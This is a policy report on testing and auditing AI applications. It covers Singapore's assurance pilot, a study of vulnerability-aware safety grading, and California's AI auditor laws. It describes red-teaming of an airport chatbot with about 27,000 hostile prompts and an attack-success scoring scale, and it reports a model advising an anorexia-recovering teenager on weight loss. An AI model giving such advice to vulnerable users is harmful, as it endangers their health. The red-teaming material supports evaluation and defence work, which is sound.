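Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Five ran into confidentiality, privacy or security limits, and four struggled to get enough time from subject experts. In three, the application gave different answers to the same question, which made results hard to repeat.

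### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital had an application that reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. It runs on a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to use the application widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed a reliable automatic check.

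It had been using an open-source score to measure the quality of summaries. Such a score can weight every claim equally, even though a wrong polyp count may make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymised reports for which specialists had recorded the correct facts and recommendation. It separately compared the application's eight facts and its recommendation with the specialists' answers. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into code to work out which recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted. Because the facts were mostly numbers and categories, ordinary scripts could mark them without an AI judge. The work took the two organisations about 30 hours.

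The application sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. Suppose either a large polyp or a high number of polyps means a return visit in three years. An application that misread the size of a large polyp would still give the right advice to a patient who also had many polyps. It would give the wrong advice to a patient who had only the large one. A tester who checked only the recommendations would miss the error in the first patient's summary.

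A test of Claude alone would have missed more, because it could have measured medical knowledge but not whether the hospital's instructions led the model to read local abbreviations correctly or apply this guideline consistently.

The results are confidential, but a sample of 100 is small for an application that might work unsupervised. If 95 of 100 recommendations were right, the true rate could plausibly be between 89 and 98 per cent. If 950 of 1,000 were right, the range would be about 94 to 96 per cent. The hospital also changed its instructions slightly so that the application would list the eight facts in a form that scripts could read. SoftServe therefore tested a slightly different application from the one doctors used.

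### An airport's chatbot

AskMax answers travellers' questions about Singapore's Changi Airport. It filters each question, looks up information in the airport's records, has a language model write an answer and checks the answer before sending it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests by two companies.

Guardrails AI tested the airport's chatbot for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic the chatbot covers, using a copy of the chatbot and a snapshot of the airport's records. An AI judge split each answer into separate claims and checked each one against those records. Another judge looked for refusals of questions that the records could have answered. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges three or four times until their decisions matched criteria it had discussed with the airport, and human reviewers checked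 a sample.

Neither check would have been possible on the model alone. If AskMax gives the wrong opening time for a luggage counter, only someone with the airport's records can tell. A refusal to discuss knives might look like sensible caution in a general safety test, but a traveller may need to know whether a kitchen knife can go in checked luggage. However, a chatbot that repeats an out-of-date record would wrongly pass.

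PRISM Eval, the other tester, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, such as hate and illegal activities. Its AI judge scored each answer from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The prompts went through the chatbot's filters as well as its model, as travellers' questions would. However, PRISM Eval had designed its attack tool mainly for models on their own, and it recommended adding techniques that target a chatbot's other components.

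PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps an attack needed, but there was no accepted standard for how many are enough. It also compared AskMax with bare models on its own leaderboard, and warned that the comparison was limited because AskMax had components besides its model. The airport had to interpret the result against its own expectations.

### From pilot to sandbox

One product in the pilot, made by the Taiwanese company Mind Interview, scores job applicants' answers to three interview questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes a test in which Fairly AI gave the tool identical answers from invented applicants of different sexes and races. Fairly AI calculated New York's impact ratios and applied the four-fifths threshold that New York's law leaves out. Like a test using résumés that differ only in the name, this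 isolates the effect of sex or race but misses any differences in how real groups of applicants phrase their answers. Mind Interview says it uses no outside foundation model to score candidates, so this is a less direct example of the hiring chain than it first appears.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and continues to match companies with testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New initiatives announced to help businesses protect data and deploy AI* (2025) reports that the sandbox also covers AI agents and risks such as leaked data, and is open to sector regulators. The AI Verify Foundation states in its terms that taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

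The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 more cases for 2026, including a hiring agent from Impress.ai and a feature on the job site JobStreet. The JobStreet feature compares a candidate's profile with a vacancy and advises the candidate on how to stand out, according to the foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*. Changi General Hospital took part again with a different product and tester, which suggests it found the first exercise worthwhile.

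IMDA has also turned the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidance. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives methods for testing five risks, including invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. It also advises on how much testing different applications need and what scores are good enough. According to the AI Verify Foundation's overview, the sandbox adds considerations that depend on how an application is used, such as unfair treatment of customers or employees and a lack of human oversight.

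### When the grader knows who is asking

The airport could judge AskMax's answers without knowing much about each traveller. But the same advice on health or money can be safe for one person and harmful to another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the grader knows who is asking.

Researchers used Reddit posts to create 48 general questions about health and personal finance, with no personal details. People who reported professional experience in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Three models answered the questions. An AI judge rated each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answering models never saw the clients' profiles, so the judge rated the same answers both times.

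| Advice | Model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

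On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe, so answers that looked safe in general scored about two points lower for the most vulnerable clients. In one example, the client was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, and a model explained how to lose weight without a gym, advising weighing oneself once or twice a week and eating slightly less. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

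Another of Kempermann and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A single father with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the model suggested putting it in savings while he decided. They object that the debt costs more than savings earn, but the next step in the model's answer was to pay off expensive debt. At the interest rates they use, a month's delay would cost him about $47.

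A second experiment added one, three or five facts about the client to the question so that the model could adapt its advice. With five facts, the average gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable clients fell from about two points to 0.7–0.9 for finance and 1.3–1.4 for health. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, probably because the two lists were nearly the same.

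The size of these gaps is doubtful. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that human experts did not validate the judge's ratings. They also told the judge that answers for highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggested, and those for low-vulnerability users 1 point higher, so as much as half of the two-point drop could come from the instructions. The gap that remained in finance after clients disclosed five facts is smaller than the one point the instructions allowed, so it is weak evidence that disclosure isn't enough. But the anorexia example doesn't depend on the scoring, and it shows clearly why a tester needs to consider particular users.

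The developer of a general-purpose model would have to imagine almost every kind of user, but the maker of a diet app or a debt-advice service has a much better idea of who its customers are and can write test profiles to match. Guardrails AI similarly created profiles of typical airport users with help from the airport's staff.

### What a model's score shows about a product

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that tests of the model alone are not enough to establish a deployed system's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people need from it. They write the system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is what the vendor puts around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees them.

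They imagine two clinical products built on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. The model's test score is the same for both, so it cannot show which product behaves better. Anyone drawing a conclusion about either product has to examine S and C or assume that they make no difference.

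Vishwarupe and colleagues then checked what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions, and only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model works. Helping users check answers matters in places like the hospital, where SoftServe suggested showing the original text beside each extracted fact so that a doctor could verify it quickly.

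They also tested three models on 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. One set told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties and offer ways to check the answer. Two raters who did not know which instructions the model had received scored how well each answer supported checking, from 0 to 2. That set raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. A vendor that relied on such instructions could therefore lose their benefit by switching models.

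The experiment is small, and GPT-4o is a much older model than Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models might differ less. The coders scored the text of the answers, and nobody tested whether users checked them. But the logical point doesn't depend on the experiment, and it fits the RUTEd study's finding that a short bias test did not predict bias in realistic tasks.

A model's score still has some use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that model tests give good evidence about models. Their argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can break into a hardened browser might do the same in any product that gives it similar tools and freedom. By contrast, a model's average score for truthfulness is little evidence of whether AskMax gets the opening hours right. Singapore's AI Safety Institute similarly treats leaderboard scores as a starting point in *How should evaluators test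 AI systems as opposed to models*, because a strong model may still fail when a company adds its own data and filters.

### Cost and comparability

Many of the pilot's tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on their part of the AskMax test, and the chatbot's developer spent roughly another week connecting the two systems. Computing costs were low.

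These figures are for fairly small tests. Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. In an article within the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would give 99.99 per cent confidence of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 times. The correct number is about 92,000 if the prompts are independent. Ten thousand would reveal the failure only 63 per cent of the time, and 300 would reveal it 3 per cent of the time. An airport chatbot that handles thousands of conversations a day would soon produce failures that a test of a few hundred cases had missed.

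Comparing the results of two applications is even harder, because the deployers chose different risks to test and tests with the same name can measure different things. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a chatbot adds that a lounge has showers and the airport's records don't mention showers, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

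The testers of the Malaysian chatbot found that the share of attacks that succeed is hard to interpret without results from other products for comparison. Which answers were acceptable also depended on local culture and law, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). A single international pass mark for offensive content would therefore be hard to justify.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing every model inside the same few standard sets of instructions and reporting a profile of results instead of one score. That would make models easier to compare, but no vendor's product is identical to the standard set-up, so each product would still need its own test. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* reports that Resaro, one of the pilot's testing firms, has tried a five-level quality index instead of a pass or fail.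 Such an index could make reports easier to read, but two products at the same level would be comparable only if their testers had examined similar risks with similar effort.

### Testing thousands of applications

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test real applications, but it reveals little about how safe applications are in general. Companies volunteered, so any that expected an embarrassing result could stay out. Those that took part chose which risks to test and kept the results private.

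If a law required such tests for 10,000 applications, at 50 to 100 hours each, one round would take 500,000 to 1 million hours, or the work of roughly 300 to 600 people full time for a year. A large economy could manage that, but many of those hours would have to come from doctors, lawyers and other specialists who know what a good answer looks like. Later rounds should take less work, because testers could reuse the questions and judges when a vendor changes its model. They would still have to update the questions as the application's purpose and records changed.

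Some of the pilot's methods would also need to change. A company facing a mandatory test has a reason to leave out risks it would do badly on, so regulators would have to set a minimum list for each kind of use, including bias for hiring tools. The airport helped set the criteria for the AI judges that scored its own chatbot. That makes sense when a company wants to improve its product, but in a mandatory audit it would let the company influence its own result. The auditor could still ask the company what its product is for, but should settle the criteria before seeing any results and have independent experts check the AI judges.

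Regulators would need to see at least the main results, which IMDA chose not to see. The pilot's participants asked for accreditation of testers and for common standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result.

Regulators could reduce the work by requiring full tests only where mistakes do serious harm, much as the three-layer blueprint uses application audits selectively. A summary used to decide when a patient returns to hospital deserves more attention than a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Similar products could also share some tests. Every airport could use the same hostile prompts, for example, but each would still have to check its chatbot's answers against its own records.

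## California's single register for AI auditors

Companies in Singapore's pilot asked for a way to accredit AI testers, and California has moved towards one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that govern AI auditors whether they examine a chatbot, a hiring tool or a frontier model. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a title for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires any company to have an audit. The register and the title don't exist yet, so for now we can judge how well one set of rules suits different audits only by applying the wording to particular cases.

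### Which audits need a registered auditor

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit "conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. An internal control is a procedure or safeguard that keeps a company within the rules, such as a requirement that a second manager approve every release.

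The first version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required, according to *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version covers audits of legally necessary controls, even if no law requires the audit itself. For example, a frontier developer might hire a firm to check its compliance with the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but the firm would probably have to register because it would be assessing controls that the developer needs to comply with the law.

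In July 2026 California had no mandatory AI audits to put on such a register, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators had removed requirements for outside audits from early versions of a bill on bias in health care, a law on companion chatbots (which people talk to for company) and SB 53. Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill that had included audits in an earlier version. AB 1018, the nearest equivalent to New York's hiring law, would have required outside audits of tools used in "consequential decisions" and was still waiting for a Senate vote.

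The first clear mandate, SB 1119, came the day after Newsom signed the register into law. It requires companies that operate companion chatbots to submit to independent child-safety audits, according to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law also imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The auditor must report whether the operator has established and followed policies and practices to comply, which is very close to AB 1405's idea of a control. The duty falls on the operator of the application, even if the chatbot runs on another company's model.

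These chatbot auditors may not have to register. AB 1405 must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by a law that becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". SB 1119's safety duties begin in July 2027. If AB 1405's effective date is 1 January 2027, when most California laws signed this year take effect, the auditors must register once registration becomes compulsory in 2029. If the effective date is 2029, AB 1405 read literally may never apply to them. Legislators probably wanted to avoid delaying audits while the agency builds the register, but the agency should settle the point before 2029.

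California also requires other audits that fall outside the definition. For example, data brokers will need an independent audit every three years from 2028, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. A check on whether a broker obeys a privacy law isn't an AI audit unless it assesses controls on an AI system.

### Whether a bias audit counts

Suppose a chatbot operator has a sound procedure for alerting parents, trained staff and a record of every alert. An auditor assessing these controls reads the procedure, checks the records and finds nothing wrong. To measure the outcome, a tester then sends the chatbot 200 messages of the kind a distressed teenager might write, and the chatbot fails to flag 60 of them.

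The two overlap more than this suggests. The filter that is supposed to flag the messages is itself a control, and a good auditor would want to know both whether it exists and whether it works. A covered audit could therefore include the 200 messages.

New York's bias audits are harder to classify because the auditor calculates impact ratios and doesn't have to look at what the vendor or the employer does to prevent bias. An audit like that would probably count in California only if it checked a particular control, such as a vendor's rule to withdraw any setting with an impact ratio below 0.8. A firm that only calculates ratios might therefore not have to register or follow the rules on independence and record-keeping, while a more thorough competitor that also examined how the vendor responds to bad results would.

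Similarly, only some dangerous-capability tests assess controls. Testing whether a model can break into a browser doesn't, but testing whether the developer's safeguards would stop a customer from using it to do so does. The definition applies equally to models and applications, but it favours assessing controls over other methods of auditing. It best fits Illinois's audits of frontier developers, which are mostly about controls.

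As late as June 2026, the version of SB 813 before legislators defined a covered audit more broadly, as one that verifies whether an AI system or model "complies with applicable state law". That definition would include an outcome test wherever the law concerns outcomes. Legislators could easily fix the narrower definition by restoring that wording.

### One set of rules, two kinds of audit

The table compares an audit of a hiring tool with an audit of a frontier developer, assuming that AB 1405 covers both.

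| Part of the machinery | Can both audits share it? | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes | Very little |
| Independence rules | Yes | Frontier auditors will have fewer, larger clients |
| Contents of the report | Mostly | Who is allowed to read it |
| Keeping records for ten years | Yes | How dangerous the records are |
| Complaints | Yes | The expertise needed to judge them |
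| Standards | No | They must suit "the system or model being audited" |
| Competence | No | It must suit the subject and scope |
| Access to evidence | AB 1405 provides none | Applicants' records in one case, unreleased models in the other |

An auditor must turn down a client if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such a tie. It also can't audit anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated. For example, a firm that designed a vendor's bias tests can't audit them, and a consultancy that wrote a developer's safety framework can't audit compliance with it. Illinois doesn't expressly forbid the second arrangement. The audit team can't include anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

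The auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. If the client follows detailed advice, a firm that returns for the second year may be in the awkward position of auditing something it partly designed.

Legislators also dropped a useful rule from the 2025 version, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and apply to the client a few days later. This is a bigger worry for frontier audits, because there are few developers and auditors and they need the same specialists.

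The same wording also gives less protection when an auditor has few clients. If a bias auditor has 50 clients of equal size and a frontier auditor has four, losing one costs the bias auditor 2 per cent of its income and the frontier auditor 25 per cent. Frontier work can be expensive even for an auditor who charges nothing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Credits spent entirely on an investigation probably wouldn't break AB 1405's rule, but an investigator who couldn't afford the work without them depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

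The auditor's report must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the client followed its own safety standards where these are within the scope. It must also describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. Disclosing gaps in access would have helped in New York, where a reader of a bias audit usually can't tell whether the vendor held back data.

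AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report to the client, but not to publish it or send a copy to the state, so each law that mandates an audit has to specify who may read the results. Under SB 1119, the Attorney General can obtain a report "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The register lists auditors but not the companies that have been audited, so it would not solve New York's problem with missing audits or help a job applicant find out whether an employer's tool has been audited.

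Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, which would help if bias came to light long after an audit. A bias auditor can comply by storing spreadsheets, though these may contain sensitive data about applicants. An auditor of frontier models might have to store working cyberattacks. Developers may prefer the arrangement Illinois allows, in which auditors read confidential material on the premises and take no copies, but auditors might then be unable to keep the evidence California requires. The agency will have to resolve this conflict, perhaps by letting developers hold sealed records for auditors.

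Any member of the public can report a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fines, and its enforcement section deals only with registered auditors, so it is unclear what would happen to an auditor who never registered.

A complaints system is also a weak way to catch lenient auditors. The client has little reason to complain about a generous report, and the people the AI system affects may never see it. Useful complaints are more likely to come from the auditor's staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation. New York's reliance on complaints had already worked badly.

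### Licensed accountants

Licensed accountants must also register, but they can follow their profession's rules on reports, independence and competence instead of AB 1405's. The profession's rules include the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and its standards for attestation, which is an accountant's formal report on someone else's claim. Accountants' reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 lists. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

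A decent argument for this is that accountants already have enforceable rules on conflicts of interest and a regulator that can take away their licence, while most AI auditors have neither. The rules also suit the work, because accountants have long audited internal controls.

Accountants' own code requires them to be competent, but a general accounting licence doesn't show that a firm has the technical skill to test a hiring tool for age bias or get past a model's safeguards. The exemption also covers any extra standards on independence or competence that the agency adopts later. If the agency required cybersecurity experience of everyone who tests frontier models, the rule would bind a specialist laboratory but apparently not an accounting firm. The Board of Accountancy might also have to decide whether a firm had carried out a capability test properly, which is very different from its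 usual work.

### What a buyer can learn from the register

A vendor that needs an audit of its résumé screener will be able to look up each auditor's certifications, the California laws under which the auditor conducts audits and a description of the auditor's services in up to 500 words. Auditors must also file their standard operating procedure, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they can redact trade secrets.

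The 2025 version would also have required each auditor to state which types of AI systems or models it was enrolling to audit. The final version leaves this out, though it is what the vendor most needs to know. The list of laws is a partial substitute. An auditor who lists SB 1119 presumably works on companion chatbots. But an auditor who lists a law against employment discrimination might know about video interviews and nothing about résumé screeners. One who lists SB 53 might be able to check a developer's paperwork but not test its model.

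Nobody checks that auditors on the register are competent before they start work. AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, including any specialised expertise, but the agency would normally discover that a team lacked those skills only after something had gone wrong. The register will carry a prominent notice that a listing isn't a recommendation by the state.

The agency could make the register much more useful by asking auditors whether they examine models, applications or companies, which methods they use and how many audits of each kind they have completed. It may adopt regulations reasonably necessary for the law's purposes, and this seems like a fair use of that power.

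### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 adds the vetting that the register lacks. An IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the measurements and methods to use. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish what applicants must submit, how it will choose among them and how it can suspend or end a designation.

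Applicants have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from such a company, provided neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, which is sensible because IVOs may hold dangerous material. Designated IVOs report each year on their methods and on any changes in funding or governance that affect their independence.

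Even so, the IVO title alone won't show what an organisation is good at. A group that tests whether models can help with biological weapons and a group that studies bias in lending could both qualify, and SB 813 doesn't require the agency to distinguish them. A federal draft from June 2026 used the same name for licensed organisations that would audit only frontier developers, so a buyer would have known what the licence meant. California could get most of that benefit by designating each IVO for a stated subject, and SB 813 doesn't prevent this.

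The criteria also refer to a system or model "in operation". That phrase fits a live hiring tool better than it fits a model still in training or under evaluation, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

### The bill that would have certified models and applications

SB 813 was very different in March 2025, when it would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence in court to any claim except intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) notes that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

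The defence would have protected companies that used the developer's AI as well as the developer. The committee imagined a firm that buys a certified AI application for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have held either company liable. Certifying one component would also have discouraged deployers from testing the finished product for dangers, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

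Certifiers could lack relevant expertise, because an organisation could design its whole plan around one part of the AI market and still certify products in any other. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the next version dropped both the presumption and certification by private bodies. It proposed a state commission instead, which by June 2026 was to write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance and an "advanced" one for companies that wanted to show they had gone well beyond it. The final law has no commission and no standards of its own.

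In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited against a standard identified under SB 813 is still "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California argued for when opposing the original bill. They pointed out that courts can already weigh a company's compliance with good standards, and argued that a company shouldn't escape liability because it met bad ones.

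Removing the legal protection was right, but it also removed companies' main reason to pay an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework. Customers, insurers or government buyers might ask for an IVO's assessment, and a later law could require one. If none of this happens, few auditors may seek the title, even though it is carefully designed.

### Whether California acted too early

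The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected in 2025 that AI auditing was too new, with no comprehensive standards for audits, no settled rules for auditors' conduct and too few people to do the work. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups later called the field "virtually non-existent" in their letter against AB 1405.

The Assembly committee's analysts replied in 2025 that many auditing firms already existed, largely because of New York's law, and named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. They also cited a KPMG survey in which 91 per cent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG sells audits, so the survey is weak support. The firms are better evidence, but their market grew up around calculating impact ratios, so it doesn't show that there are enough people to audit frontier developers.

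Their other, stronger reply was that developers already test their own products without common standards, and the public sees little of that testing. The lack of standards is therefore at least as good a reason to distrust developers as to distrust outside auditors.

By July 2026 the committee's analysts were using the industry's objection as an argument for the register. They concluded that California kept failing to pass audit mandates because it had no rules on who could conduct audits, what standards applied and how independent auditors had to be. If a state waits for a mature profession before requiring audits, and waits for mandatory audits before regulating the profession, it will do neither. Starting with registration and conduct rules is a reasonable way to avoid this, since different kinds of audit can share them.

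The law's largest gap is standards. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". There may be none for a frontier model, in which case registered auditors would have to choose their own methods, as in Illinois. The Alliance for Secure AI had supported SB 813 partly because the proposed commission would keep standards up to date as the technology changed. The final law gives the agency the lighter task of identifying existing standards, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

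The Chamber of Commerce argued against the commission, reasonably doubting that seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity, education and every other field to maintain standards for all of them. Separate working groups for hiring, medicine and frontier models would address this better than one group for AI in general, but SB 813 leaves that choice to the agency.

Other states are taking different approaches. TechNet pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face several incompatible sets of "best practices". Virginia has been more cautious, with a study of licensing under HB 797. A study avoids locking in bad rules but gives the state no experience of administering a scheme.

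TechNet also feared that California would create parallel audit regimes for the same technology. SB 813 addresses this concern by directing the agency to match existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. But this applies only to the requirements for IVOs. Neither law specifies when the auditor of a hiring tool may rely on someone else's audit of the model inside it.

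## How cloud customers reuse their provider's audit

Cloud computing has a working answer to the question California left open. A company that rents servers from Microsoft can't send its own auditor into Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft couldn't admit one from every customer. Microsoft therefore has an accounting firm examine its controls and lets customers read the report. A customer's auditor can rely on that report instead of repeating the work.

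Auditors of products built on a general-purpose model could reuse an audit of that model in the same way. Such reuse works well for security and records of changes, but poorly for bias.

### What the provider's auditor examines

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports are accountants' reports on a company's internal controls. Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* describes the kind Microsoft publishes for its Azure cloud service. This kind covers security, availability, confidentiality and whether the system processes data correctly. The auditor judges whether Microsoft has described its system fairly, whether the controls suit their purpose and whether they worked throughout a stated period. For example, if a control requires that staff lose access to customers' data on the day they leave, the auditor could check when access ended for a sample of former staff.

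The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, has detailed rules on relying on such work. The rules apply to financial audits of companies that outsource some processing, such as payroll. They don't govern SOC 2 reports, but both systems treat suppliers similarly. *AS 2601* separates reports that only describe controls and assess their design from reports that also test whether the controls work. An auditor can use the first kind to plan an audit but can't treat it as evidence that the controls were effective.

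One examination can serve several standards. Azure's auditor combines its SOC 2 examination with checks against a cloud security framework and C5, a German government catalogue, and examines overlapping controls only once. An AI auditor could similarly check a developer's access controls once for several laws.

### When the supplier has a supplier

In the hiring example, the vendor's auditor can deal with the model developer in either of two ways set out in the PCAOB's *AI 18* ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation").

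Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor examines the relevant controls at both companies. Under the *carve-out method*, the auditor examines only the vendor's controls and states that the developer's are outside the audit. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a carve-out report must still describe what the supplier does and the types of controls the vendor expects it to have. The vendor might say it expects the developer to keep résumés confidential and give notice before changing the model.

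The vendor chooses the method, but it may be unable to choose an inclusive report, because the developer is not its auditor's client and may not give the auditor the evidence needed. A developer with thousands of customers would have good reason to refuse most of their auditors access. Carve-outs would therefore probably be normal for AI, with the developer commissioning one report of its own for all its customers.

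A vendor must disclose that an important supplier exists and what it does, or the auditor may have to issue a qualified or adverse opinion. The vendor doesn't ordinarily have to name the supplier. A rule for AI should be stricter, because a reader who doesn't know which model a hiring tool uses can't look for an audit of that model.

### The controls a customer must run itself

A provider's controls sometimes work only if the customer has controls of its own. A payroll company can calculate wages correctly and still pay the wrong people if the employer never checks changes to the staff list. Auditors call the employer's checks complementary user entity controls, and Microsoft lists its customers' responsibilities at the end of the Azure report. If the provider's controls can't achieve their purpose without the customer's, the provider's auditor has to make its opinion conditional on the customer's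 controls. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the customer's auditor should then check that the customer is carrying them out.

A model developer could attach similar conditions to an audit of its model. For a vendor of hiring tools, they might be to:

- use a fixed version of the model, and test a new version before switching to it
- keep to the forms of output that the developer tested, such as scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts
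- record which version of the model and instructions produced each score
- report suspected bias to the developer

The vendor would in turn need to set conditions for the employer, such as keeping the cut-off within the range the vendor has tested and recording whom recruiters interview. Both lists of conditions would fit naturally in the information that EU law requires developers and vendors to pass along the chain.

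Developers can also use conditions to avoid responsibility. A developer that requires vendors to "test for bias" has moved the work to them, and its own clean audit then shows very little about bias. Conditions should be specific enough for an auditor to check, and the vendor must be able to meet them. For example, a vendor can't meet a condition to keep using a fixed version of a model after the developer has withdrawn that version.

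### What the hiring tool's auditor could rely on

Financial auditors who rely on someone else's report remain responsible for their own conclusion. Under the PCAOB's rules, they have to look into the other auditor's reputation and decide whether the tests are relevant and recent enough. They also can't cite the report as part of the basis for their opinion, because that would suggest the two auditors share responsibility. An auditor of a hiring tool who followed the same rule couldn't excuse a missed problem by saying somebody else had audited the model.

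The table applies this approach to the hiring tool.

| Matter | What the tool's auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Security of the developer's systems | Rely on the developer's report, if it covers the service the vendor uses and a recent enough period |
| Notice of model changes | Rely on the report for the developer's procedure, then check that the vendor received the notices and acted on them |
| The developer's tests of the model on résumés | Accept the documented results for that version of the model, and use them to decide what to test in the tool |
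| The vendor's instructions and settings | Test the finished tool |
| Selection rates among real applicants | Calculate them from the employer's own records |

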